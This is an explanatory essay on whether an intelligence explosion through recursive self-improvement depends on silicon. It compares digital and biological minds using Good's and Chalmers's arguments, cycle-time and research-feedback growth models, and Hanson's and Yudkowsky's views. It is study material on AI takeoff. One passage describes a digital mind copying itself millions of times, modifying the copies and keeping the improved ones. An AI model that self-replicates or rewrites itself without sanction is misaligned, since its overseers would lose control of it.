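# Does an intelligence explosion require silicon? Recursive self-improvement in machines, brains and other minds

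## What is an intelligence explosion, and does the argument for it mention silicon?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to far beyond human intelligence through recursive self-improvement. A mind improves itself or builds a more capable successor, and the resulting mind is better at making further improvements. The idea goes back to the late 1950s. Since then computer scientists, philosophers and economists have argued about whether an intelligence explosion could happen and how quickly it would run, and almost all of them have pictured it happening in computers.

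The physical system a mind runs on is called its substrate. Computers are one kind of substrate, and living neurons are another. Human minds, which run on neurons, invented the computer, so it isn't obvious why an intelligence explosion would need silicon, the material of ordinary computer chips. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the argument for an explosion assumes.

### An argument about designers

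The standard version of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the intelligence of man "would be left far behind". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, quotes a 1959 report in which Good already expected an "explosion" once people could set a good enough machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, to design a better one.

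The argument relies on the claim that anyone who beats humans at every intellectual task also beats them at designing minds, because designing minds is an intellectual task. This claim doesn't specify what the designer is made of, so the word "machine" adds very little to the argument. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity" for such an event, used broader wording in *Technological Singularity* (2003), which describes greater-than-human intelligence creating "still more intelligent entities".

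Good was also flexible about materials. He said he would not discuss transistors, diodes or cryogenics, though he then praised cryogenics for its low power consumption. He thought early builders might conceivably use DNA, and he wondered whether a machine with chemical neurons could feel pain. He thought the machine would most likely be a very large artificial neural network, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters.

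Good had also considered a route without machines. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, asked what would follow if machine intelligence had a ceiling. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of "explosive" development would lie in "specially bred men and women", who might then break the ceiling for machines. This was a fallback, since he thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling exists. It was also a more limited idea than the machine version. By "explosive" he meant scientific progress far faster than any before, and he did not explain how the bred geniuses would produce greater geniuses in turn.

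Substrate does come up indirectly in Good's reply to B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer. Bowden had argued on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a person, because people can already make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion, and that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. This reply assumes that spending more produces a cleverer machine. Parents can't get a cleverer brain that way, and Good had suggested in a note to the 1962 essay that the human head may already be about as large as it can get without making its owner top-heavy. So the argument for an explosion doesn't specify a material, but the reason for expecting one from machines is that more money can make them cleverer,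 which doesn't seem to be true of brains.

### From human level to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, later broke the argument into steps so that a critic would have to say which one fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

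1. There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. The timings are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to build the next system.

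He offers two main reasons for the equivalence premise. The brain is a machine, so a close enough simulation of it would behave as it does. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who have some foresight should manage it faster. He adds that the premise does not require AI to be a computational system. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If Penrose is right, engineers could still try to build devices that exploit the same processes, and the premise would still hold.

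Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method of making minds extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. If people write the first AI as a program, they can probably improve it, as they could almost every program so far. If they train it with a learning algorithm, they can improve the algorithm or train for longer. But the usual way of making a human-level mind is to have a child, and Chalmers points out that getting better at this does not lead to more intelligent children.

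He says that reproduction is "not obviously extendible" and that genetic engineering may one day change this. Retellings tend to omit this caution. LessWrong's *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence*, an entry on a forum devoted to rationality and AI, gives reproduction as a known non-extendible method, which rules out by definition a biological route that he leaves open. He also doubts that simulating a brain is extendible by itself, because a more accurate simulation of a brain is no cleverer than the brain. Extendible and non-extendible methods therefore do not correspond to silicon and biological ones.

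The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the extension premise needs only one modest improvement, enough to get from AI to AI+. He expects more intelligent systems to then find new methods, so no single method has to be extendible without limit.

The amplification premise restates Good's argument as an induction. AI₀ creates the first AI+ system, AI₁. Because AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, it can create a system, AI₂, that is more intelligent than any AI₀ could create, and so on. Chalmers notes that AI₀ may be human, so the chain can start with a designer made of neurons. The material of the successors remains in dispute.

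### Does a smarter mind design smarter minds?

The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is more intelligent than its predecessor by a factor $\delta$ greater than 1, intelligence grows by a factor of $\delta^n$ after $n$ generations. At 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

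Figures like these require a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" is meaningful, and there may not be one. Chalmers admits that an argument which works on one scale will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one, so he limits it to measures that roughly match intuition. He also shows that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence". It needs only some capacity $G$, such as programming ability, where systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. But $G$ must also correlate with other abilities people care about, like doing science, or the explosion will be in something of little interest.

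He lists three ways the thesis may fail. One is that there may be an upper limit to intelligence not far above the human level. He finds this hard to believe, since it would be odd if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit. But a limit need not be the same for every substrate. If skull size limits the intelligence of brains, for example, that limit would not apply to a mind without a skull.

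Returns may also diminish. Suppose a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every generation still builds a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers thinks this is perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. His example is the difference in ability between Turing and an average human, which led to a computer rather than nothing of importance.

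In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad says this answer rests on far too little evidence. He points out that Turing is one data point from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but by the 2000s they won approval for fewer than one. On his account, this kind of decline comes from the problems themselves and has little to do with who is working on them. If so, it is as much a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion in brains as one in software.

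He allows one partial exception. Part of the decline comes from the growing stock of knowledge a researcher has to master, and artificial agents should cope with that better than people do. He also acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. The outcome therefore depends on how steep the decline is compared with the growth in research effort, and a better supply of researchers would help that effort grow.

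The remaining possible failure is that intelligence may not bring design ability. Thorstad again uses the example of Turing, many of whose contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. One could instead treat design ability as the capacity that grows, as Chalmers's general version allows, but it is unclear whether the machines Turing designed had any design ability. The objection seems right about this example. It leaves the proportionality thesis without much support, but does not show the thesis to be false. In his reply, Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had taken up the thesis, since the success of his arguments may largely depend on it.

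Chalmers's 2010 argument requires only that there be some property, which he labels φ, such that humans can create an AI+ with φ and each system with φ can create a better one that also has φ. The thesis does not have to hold for all possible minds. He leaves φ unspecified, so it could be "runs on a digital computer", "has a genome that its designers can rewrite", or something nobody has thought of. Under this argument, an explosion follows if a suitable φ exists, which leaves open which substrates have one.

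Chalmers reports a possible parody of Good's argument, from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, that is a good test of how far the reasoning applies to people. A superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Since teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects that. Chalmers argues that we may not know how to train a superteacher by simply extending what we do now, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, particularly once they reach the brain's capacity limits. The argument can be put in the same form for humans, but its premises may not be true of them.

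### Faster is not the same as smarter

People often run the intelligence explosion together with a different idea, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped to found a research institute on AI risk, gave a very short version of it on a mailing list in 1996. Computer power doubles every two years, Yudkowsky wrote, and once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two subjective years. The first doubling after that takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

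$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

at which point computer power is infinite. No researcher has to become any smarter along the way. The economist Robin Hanson had already objected that the task of getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over it, which is the worry about proportionality in an early form. Yudkowsky's answer was that recursive doubling of hardware would outrun any task. Hanson (1996), posting to the same list, replied that "computer power does not equal smartness".

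Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had worked out a more careful model a decade before. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let $c$ be the effective size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with 1 as the size of the human community. He wrote $x$ for the computing power a dollar buys and $R$ for the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

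$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

The left-hand equation says that money buys researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The right-hand one says that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set $A$ at about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the two equations give

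$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R.$$

The square makes this growth explosive. A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its square reaches infinity at a definite time, while ordinary exponential growth stays finite at every date. Solomonoff put that time at about 11 years for $R = 0.1$ and about 4.6 years for $R = 1$. He did not believe in the infinity, noting that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. His more modest estimate was growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

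Strictly, $c$ counts researchers and doesn't account for how clever each one is. The model also assumes that each researcher is as good at making computers cheaper as the last, so it doesn't allow for a fall in research productivity. Thorstad cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

Both men derive the acceleration from a trend in the price or power of manufactured hardware. Neurons have never followed such a trend, so the speed explosion depends on engineered hardware in a way that Good's argument does not. Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, although he concedes in his reply that the distinction blurs at the extremes. A being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would look superintelligent to anyone watching. Chalmers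 also uses speed in his own argument for an intelligence explosion. His induction shows only that AI++ would come eventually, so to conclude that it would come "soon after" AI+, he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our own.

### Three meanings of substrate-independence

People who call the intelligence explosion "substrate-independent" may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

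Substrate-independence of intelligence is the claim that intelligence can exist in different materials. The equivalence premise requires something like this claim. Arguments about consciousness and embodiment are objections to it, and Chalmers avoids those about consciousness by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour.

To call the argument substrate-independent is to claim that its premises hold for any sufficiently capable mind, whatever it runs on. This is a much stronger claim, because every such mind would need an extendible method of making its successors and would have to satisfy the proportionality thesis. Chalmers doesn't make this claim, and he doesn't need to because he leaves φ unspecified.

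Substrate-independence of the pace is the claim that an intelligence explosion would run equally fast in any material. Chalmers rejects this claim because, although he thinks enhanced brains could begin an explosion, he expects biology to limit their speed.

Intelligence could be substrate-independent without the extension premise holding for every substrate. Suppose a woman and a computer program are equally good at research on minds, by every test anyone can devise. Accepting that this is possible means accepting the substrate-independence of intelligence. Now ask each of them for a successor that is 10 per cent better and runs on the same kind of substrate. The program changes its learning algorithm, trains a new version and checks that it is better. The woman understands the theory just as well, but she can make another brain only by having a child, and nobody can tell her how to turn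 the theory into the child's neurons. The extension premise therefore holds for the program and fails for her, although they are equally intelligent.

Suppose that geneticists then solve her problem, and that every generation of her descendants achieves the same 10 per cent gain. The premises now hold for both lineages, apart from the timing. If a child needs 25 years before she can do research, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain take more than twelve centuries. If the program needs a year per generation, they take 49 years. "Soon after" meant within decades, so on these numbers only the program's descendants have an intelligence explosion.

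## Which features of a substrate would speed up self-improvement?

The woman's descendants fall centuries behind the program's because their cycle time is longer. Cycle time is the time from starting to design an improved mind until that mind can do research itself. The substrate affects both cycle time and the number of researchers a successful design yields. People who expect machines to outpace brains usually list more advantages than these, but several have little to do with either factor.

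### The case for digital minds

The best-known list comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage, which has ten entries, half of them about hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs through about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange optical signals at the speed of light. A brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons and must fit inside a skull, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. People can hold only four or five items in working memory. Brains also tire after a few hours of work and start to decay after a few decades.

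Bostrom uses signal speeds to estimate how large a mind could be if a signal had to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. A brain would have to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet. The limit for brains is roughly eighty times the volume of a human brain, and the skull and the food supply restrict brain size long before the speed of nerve signals does.

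The rest of the list concerns software. Engineers can change a program's settings and see what happens, which is much harder with living tissue. They can copy a trained program exactly, onto as many machines as they have, while a new brain grows slowly and remembers nothing its parents learned. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has since stressed this feature. Identical copies could share a goal, which would spare them the rivalry and bargaining of human groups. A billion copies could also pool their memories every hour, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned. Finally, designers could add specialised machinery for programming or engineering, much as evolution gave people such machinery for vision.

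Some of these advantages would not apply to every digital mind. Pooling memories requires a common format, which Bostrom says the first whole brain emulations (detailed computer simulations of particular brains) would lack. He also concedes that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers when he wrote.

Two years earlier, Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) had made a similar case in a different order. It groups the advantages under hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and adds a group of human handicaps, such as a tendency to answer an easier question than the one asked. Its most useful comparison here is between raising a child and copying a digital mind. A child takes nine months to gestate and then close to two or even three decades before it can do productive work, and raising one in the United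 States cost between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over 18 years. Copying a digital mind is quick and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it.

### Clock rate is not speed of thought

The factor of ten million compares how often the parts of each system switch, which is a poor measure of how long either system takes to have a thought. A processor core carries out a few small steps of arithmetic in one tick, while billions of other neurons are at work in the time between two spikes of a single neuron. Bostrom points out that anything the brain does in under a second can't use much more than a hundred steps in sequence, so when someone recognises a face in half a second, the brain must be doing an enormous amount of work in parallel.

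Clock rate alone doesn't determine how fast a machine can think. Sotala cites an estimate that emulating a brain in real time would take between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations a second. Even at the lowest figure, a single 2 GHz processor doing one operation per tick would need about 500 million seconds, or nearly sixteen years, to emulate one second of thought. A mind designed from scratch might need far fewer operations. Sotala also cites an estimate of $10^{11}$ operations a second, at which the same processor would take 50 seconds. In practice, many processors would share the work, and with enough of them the machine could think faster than a person.

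Adding processors has limits of its own. Amdahl's law, which Sotala uses here, gives the speed-up from $n$ processors when a fraction $f$ of the work can run in parallel:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}.$$

If 95 per cent of a program's work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it just under 20 times faster, and adding more can never make it more than 20 times faster. Sotala suggests that extra processors might still give a mind something like a larger working memory, letting it consider more at once without reaching any one conclusion sooner.

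The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose that designing a better brain takes five years and raising the child who has it takes twenty. If the designers thought a hundred times faster, the design would take about 18 days, but the whole cycle would still take just over twenty years. If a program's cycle were instead nine months of design and three months of training, the same speed-up would cut it from a year to about three months. Faster thought shortens only the thinking, so the other steps take up a larger share of the cycle as thought speeds up.

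### Which advantages compound?

The legal philosopher John Danaher reviewed Sotala's paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He found the case for decisive advantages reasonably powerful but the link to an intelligence explosion a little sketchy, because the advantages also have to be of a kind that could lead to recursive improvement. This seems right, and it means that many of the advantages on both lists can't explain an explosion. A mind that never tires might work three times as many hours as a person, which is a large gain, but later generations can't repeat it. Removing a particular bias is also a one-time gain.

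Editability is different because designers use it in every cycle. If they can change one part of a mind without altering the rest, they can find out what the change did and build on it. In a scenario Sotala describes, a digital mind makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, each with a different modification. It tests the copies intensively over an extended period, deletes those whose changes did harm or nothing, and keeps the rest. Designers can search this way for improvements they couldn't have predicted, so they don't need a good theory of intelligence.

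With brains, the same experiment would need thousands of children, who would differ in many ways besides the intended change. The results would arrive decades later, and the experimenters could not discard the failures.

Testing copies in parallel lets designers try more ideas per cycle, but it doesn't shorten each test. If a modification causes trouble only after a year of experience, testing a million copies side by side will still take a year to reveal it, unless the copies run faster than real time.

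Copyability also means that once one program turns out to be a better researcher, every available computer can run it the same day, with no need to educate each copy. Producing a thousand more brilliant children would require repeating the procedure a thousand times and then educating each child, and education takes up most of the human cycle.

How editable digital minds would be is less certain. A mind has to understand its own architecture to know which changes are sensible. Sotala thinks designers could build an AI to be easy to understand, but an uploaded human brain might be as obscure to itself as brains are to neuroscientists. He also raises the possibility that general intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, in which case improving it might be slow on any substrate. Whether present AI systems can usefully edit themselves is an empirical question,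 and running on silicon does not guarantee that they can.

### How much difference does cycle time make?

If each cycle brings a 10 per cent gain, a hundredfold rise again takes 49 cycles. The table shows how long those cycles would take under different illustrative assumptions.

| Length of each cycle | Time for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 1,225 years |
| 1 year | 49 years |
| 3 months | about 12 years |
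| 2 years at first, then half as long each time | just under 4 years |
| As in the row above, but never less than 3 months | 15 years |

Larger gains per cycle could make up for slow cycles, but they would have to be very large. A lineage with 25-year generations would have only two generations in which to roughly match the one-year program's hundredfold rise, so each generation would have to be ten times as capable as its parents. If each were only twice as capable, the hundredfold rise would take seven generations, or 175 years.

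The four-year figure uses the shrinking intervals of the speed explosion, which eventually become impossibly short. The 49th cycle would last less than a quarter of a microsecond, in which time light travels about 67 metres. Nobody could train and test a mind that fast, whatever it ran on. The three-month minimum is more realistic for current methods. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives about three months as the time it takes to train a new leading AI model. Some changes made after training take much less time, while new chip technology takes many months to reach the existing stock of chips, and new chip factories take years to build.

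In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that recent models have neglected cycle time, which he calls "generation time". He shows that if cycles can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any period, so capability can't become infinite by a definite date, however large the gains are. The same is true if cycles shrink too slowly, as when they take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, because their total time still grows without limit. If they shrink fast enough, capability can become infinite by a definite date even when each cycle adds the same amount. With a minimum cycle time and a constant percentage gain per cycle, capability grows exponentially. A gain of 10 per cent every three months comes to about 46 per cent a year, and 10 per cent every 25 years comes to less than 0.4 per cent a year.

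The first nuclear reactor shows how much the time between generations can affect the speed of growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fission products, and without these the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is more than a thousand times faster for the same gain per generation. Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend this as an argument by analogy, and the example doesn't show what the gain would be for minds.

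Whether quick cycles matter depends on the size of the gains. In Chalmers's example, where each gain is half the previous one, the total stops near 21 per cent on any substrate. A program with one-year cycles would have nearly all of this after five years, and a family with 25-year cycles would reach the same level after 125 years.

### A growth model with three kinds of feedback

So far the gain per cycle has been an assumption. In practice it depends on how much research people or machines do and on how hard the remaining problems are. Economists have an equation for this, which Ord traces to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. With units chosen to remove a constant, it is

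$$\frac{dA}{dt} = S^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta},$$

where $A$ is capability and $S$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to effort. At $\lambda = 1$, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and a lower value means that researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast improvements get harder as capability rises, like Thorstad's pond with fewer and fewer easy fish. If $\beta$ were 0, a constant effort would raise $A$ by the same percentage every year.

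Take $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, start with $A = S = 1$, and measure time in decades. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for brains. With $\beta = 0.5$ the equation becomes simpler if one follows the square root of $A$:

$$\frac{d\sqrt{A}}{dt} = \frac{S}{2}.$$

Suppose first that effort never changes, because the same number of equally able researchers carry on indefinitely. Then $S$ stays at 1, the square root of $A$ rises by a half every decade, and

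$$A = \left(1 + \frac{t}{2}\right)^2.$$

This is polynomial growth. Capability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each decade.

Now let every improvement feed back into research immediately, so that $S = A$. This is roughly the situation of a program whose improvements at once give its owners more or better researchers on the same computers. The square root of $A$ now rises at a rate proportional to its own square, and the solution is

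$$A = \left(1 - \frac{t}{2}\right)^{-2}.$$

Capability reaches 4 after ten years, 16 after fifteen and 400 after nineteen. It goes to infinity at twenty years, but by then the equation, like Solomonoff's, no longer applies.

Finally, suppose that each improvement makes people smarter, but that they need 25 years to grow up and join the effort. Research effort at any moment then equals the capability of 25 years earlier, or

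$$\frac{d\sqrt{A}}{dt} = \frac{A(t - 2.5)}{2}.$$

No improved researcher arrives in the first 25 years, so $A$ follows the same path as with fixed effort and reaches only about 5. With immediate feedback, $A$ would have gone to infinity at year 20. After year 25, the improved generations start to arrive and $A$ grows faster than it would with fixed effort.

| Years | Fixed effort | Feedback after 25 years | Immediate feedback |
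|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 400 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | diverged at 20 years |
| 50 | 12 | 33 | |
| 75 | 23 | about 520 | |
| 100 | 36 | about 48,000 | |

A hundredfold rise takes 18 years with immediate feedback, about 62 years with the 25-year lag and 180 years with fixed effort. With a one-year lag, which might be realistic for a program that has to train each successor, it takes about 22 years.

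In the lagged case, capability never becomes infinite, because research effort during any 25-year stretch depends only on capability in the previous stretch. That was finite, so capability can rise only by a finite amount before the next stretch begins. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the model in general, with any fixed lag above zero and any returns. The result applies to software as much as to brains, since even a three-month lag rules out infinite capability.

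Growth can still keep accelerating. Li and colleagues show that when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, the logarithm of $A$ eventually grows by a factor of $\lambda/\beta$ in each lag period. In the example, $\lambda/\beta$ is 2, so in the long run the number of digits in $A$ doubles every 25 years. A biological lineage with such returns would improve slowly at first and extremely fast later. Growth can also be alarming without any change in the shape of the curve. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

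### When does feedback lead to an explosion?

Immediate feedback doesn't guarantee an explosion. If $S$ is proportional to $A$, the equation becomes $dA/dt = A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$, up to a constant, and capability diverges only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. When they are equal, growth is exponential. If $\beta$ is raised to 1.5 in the example, $A$ follows $(1 + t/2)^2$, the same curve that fixed effort produced when $\beta$ was 0.5. Growth doesn't explode in this case, even if designers can edit the mind at will, copy it freely and put it to work without delay, because the problems get harder faster than the researchers improve.

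The difficulty of the problems mainly decides whether there is an intelligence explosion, and the substrate mainly sets its pace. But the substrate also influences whether there is one, because it affects how much research effort rises with capability. Suppose a programmer finds a way to run an AI researcher on half the computing power. The same computers can then run twice as many researchers, so effort doubles even though no researcher has become more capable. A brain that needed half the energy would only reduce the amount of food its owner needs. To increase research effort, biologists would have to make each brain better at research or produce more brains, and producing more takes a generation.

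We can add this to the model by letting effort grow as $A^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures how strongly improvements feed back into effort. An explosion then requires $\lambda\eta > \beta$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, capability explodes when $\eta$ is 1, grows exponentially when $\eta$ is 0.5, and grows at a falling percentage rate when $\eta$ is lower. An explosion could therefore occur on only one of two substrates that face equally hard problems, because improvements on the other add fewer researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a condition of this form for gains in efficiency and a separate one for gains in capability, and its model explodes only if both hold.

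Ord similarly objects that if $A$ is the efficiency with which an AI system does human-level research, the model describes what he calls a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their intelligence need not. He thinks this may be a useful lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming smarter, but an explosion of intelligence itself still has to be modelled.

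The best estimates of the returns come from software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, report central estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, all above the threshold of 1. They add that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial. Li and colleagues quote one interval from their work that runs from about 0.73 to 2.09. Davidson and colleagues give a chance of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside human bottlenecks such as regulation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes that the returns may be high enough but the evidence isn't conclusive.

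The ratio is much less favourable for technology across the whole economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 2.4$, which gives about 0.3. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because "technology" in an economy and "efficiency" in AI software are different quantities. There is no comparable estimate for brains, since nobody has yet put a generation of deliberately improved brains to work on improving brains, so any claim about whether biology would pass the threshold is a guess.

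Even so, the model can show how the lag would affect growth if the returns were equal. For illustration, Li and colleagues combine a ratio of 1.386, from Chan and colleagues' central estimates, with a three-month lag. In the long run, the logarithm of $A$ then doubles about every 6.4 months. The doubling time is proportional to the lag, so with a 25-year lag it would be about 53 years.

The equation has no ceiling on capability, and it treats $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as constants, though the returns could fall sharply after the first few improvements. It has one kind of input, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this changes the condition for an explosion. The equation also omits data and tasks that resist automation, both of which Chan and colleagues mention. It keeps the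 lag constant, although better training methods might shorten it for machines, and a treatment that improved adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up.

Research effort, $S$, can also grow without better minds, because societies can educate more people and pay more of them to do research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts this growth at about 4 per cent a year, close to the average since 1930. With the values above for the whole economy, the model gives steady technological growth of $0.75 \times 4 / 2.4$, or 1.25 per cent a year, without any change in the human brain.

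## Have humans already been improving their own intelligence?

People have long been making themselves better at discovery, most recently through education and research budgets. Farming fed specialists who had time to invent things, and science gave later generations better methods of discovery. Each advance made others easier, so human history looks like a long case of recursive self-improvement. After some ten thousand years, it still hasn't produced anything like Chalmers's AI++. Whether that is evidence against an intelligence explosion depends on what people have been improving.

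### Better knowledge, same brain

Yudkowsky thinks people have improved almost everything about how they think except the brain. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), an essay from his debate with Hanson, he divides the work behind something like a bridge into levels. Natural selection produced the engineer's brain. The brain runs algorithms, such as those for vision and memory, that its owner can't observe. People used these algorithms to develop science, which is knowledge about how to get knowledge. Through science they learned about gravity, which helped them design the bridge.

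Knowledge feeds back into this process by leading to better methods and letting a society support more inventors. But nobody has used it to rewrite the brain's algorithms, whereas an AI could rewrite its own. If someone asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and it finds one that improves on the method it uses itself, it can install the new method and do its next piece of work with a better memory.

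Yudkowsky compares this to a bond that pays 10 dollars a year. An owner who spends the interest has received 30 dollars after three years, while an owner who reinvests it gets growing payments. He says knowledge has grown roughly exponentially with a constant brain, so he expects faster than exponential growth if that knowledge is also used to improve the brain. On a mailing list, he was more cautious and called the growth of human culture "accelerating" but not exponential.

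He also says that being able to rewrite oneself may achieve almost nothing. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into processor instructions, can optimise its own code, but it might become 50 per cent faster and then be unable to improve further. Hanson (2010) gives a different reason for doubt in *Is the City-ularity Near?*. He argues that cities work well because people have got many details right, and that no grand theory would let a planner design a vastly better one from scratch. He expects minds to improve in the same piecemeal way. If he is right, a mind that could edit itself would still have to work through the details, as human culture has, though perhaps faster.

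The brain may have changed somewhat too. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky mentions genetic evidence that human evolution sped up by up to a hundredfold after farming began. He suspects that much of this involved skin colour or the digestion of milk and wheat, but he allows that evolution may account for some of humanity's recent gains. He considers any such change tiny compared with the difference between humans and chimpanzees, whose cortex is about a quarter the volume of ours.

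### Would culture reach superintelligence unaided?

In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's original paper, Hanson agrees that superintelligence will probably arrive within centuries, but doubts that anyone needs a special argument about minds designing minds to expect it. He instead extends existing trends. One is the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores in rich countries by about three points a decade over roughly a century. Another is the growth of culture and technology. Hanson cares about the ability of a whole civilisation, and he says that on many mental tasks we are already as far beyond the people of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse.

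Chalmers replied that this ignores timing. At three points a decade, scores would rise by

$$3 \times 30 = 90 \text{ points in 300 years},$$

which he counts as AI+ but not AI++. Test designers usually set 15 points to one standard deviation, so 90 points is six of them. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion is that far above the average. No test measures anything reliably at that distance, but the comparison gives a rough idea of the gap. The average person of the 24th century would match the few cleverest people alive now, whereas AI++ would be as far above those people as they are above a mouse.

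Chalmers accepts that cultural growth may be more powerful than the Flynn effect. But Hanson's comparison with the mouse covers 100,000 years, and making the same change in 300 years would require progress to be more than three hundred times faster. Chalmers says Hanson gives no argument for such a speed-up.

Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 100,000 years when people foraged and about every 1,000 years once they farmed. Over the past century of industry, the world economy has doubled about every 15 years. Growth became about 100 times faster at the first change and nearly 70 times faster at the second. Another jump of that size would make the world economy double every two or three months. Hanson thinks that a new era, if one is coming, should start within a century or so, because the industrial era already seems to have had more doublings than either earlier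 era.

Hanson extrapolates from two transitions and doesn't say what would cause the third. If thinking machines caused it, human culture would not have reached superintelligence unaided.

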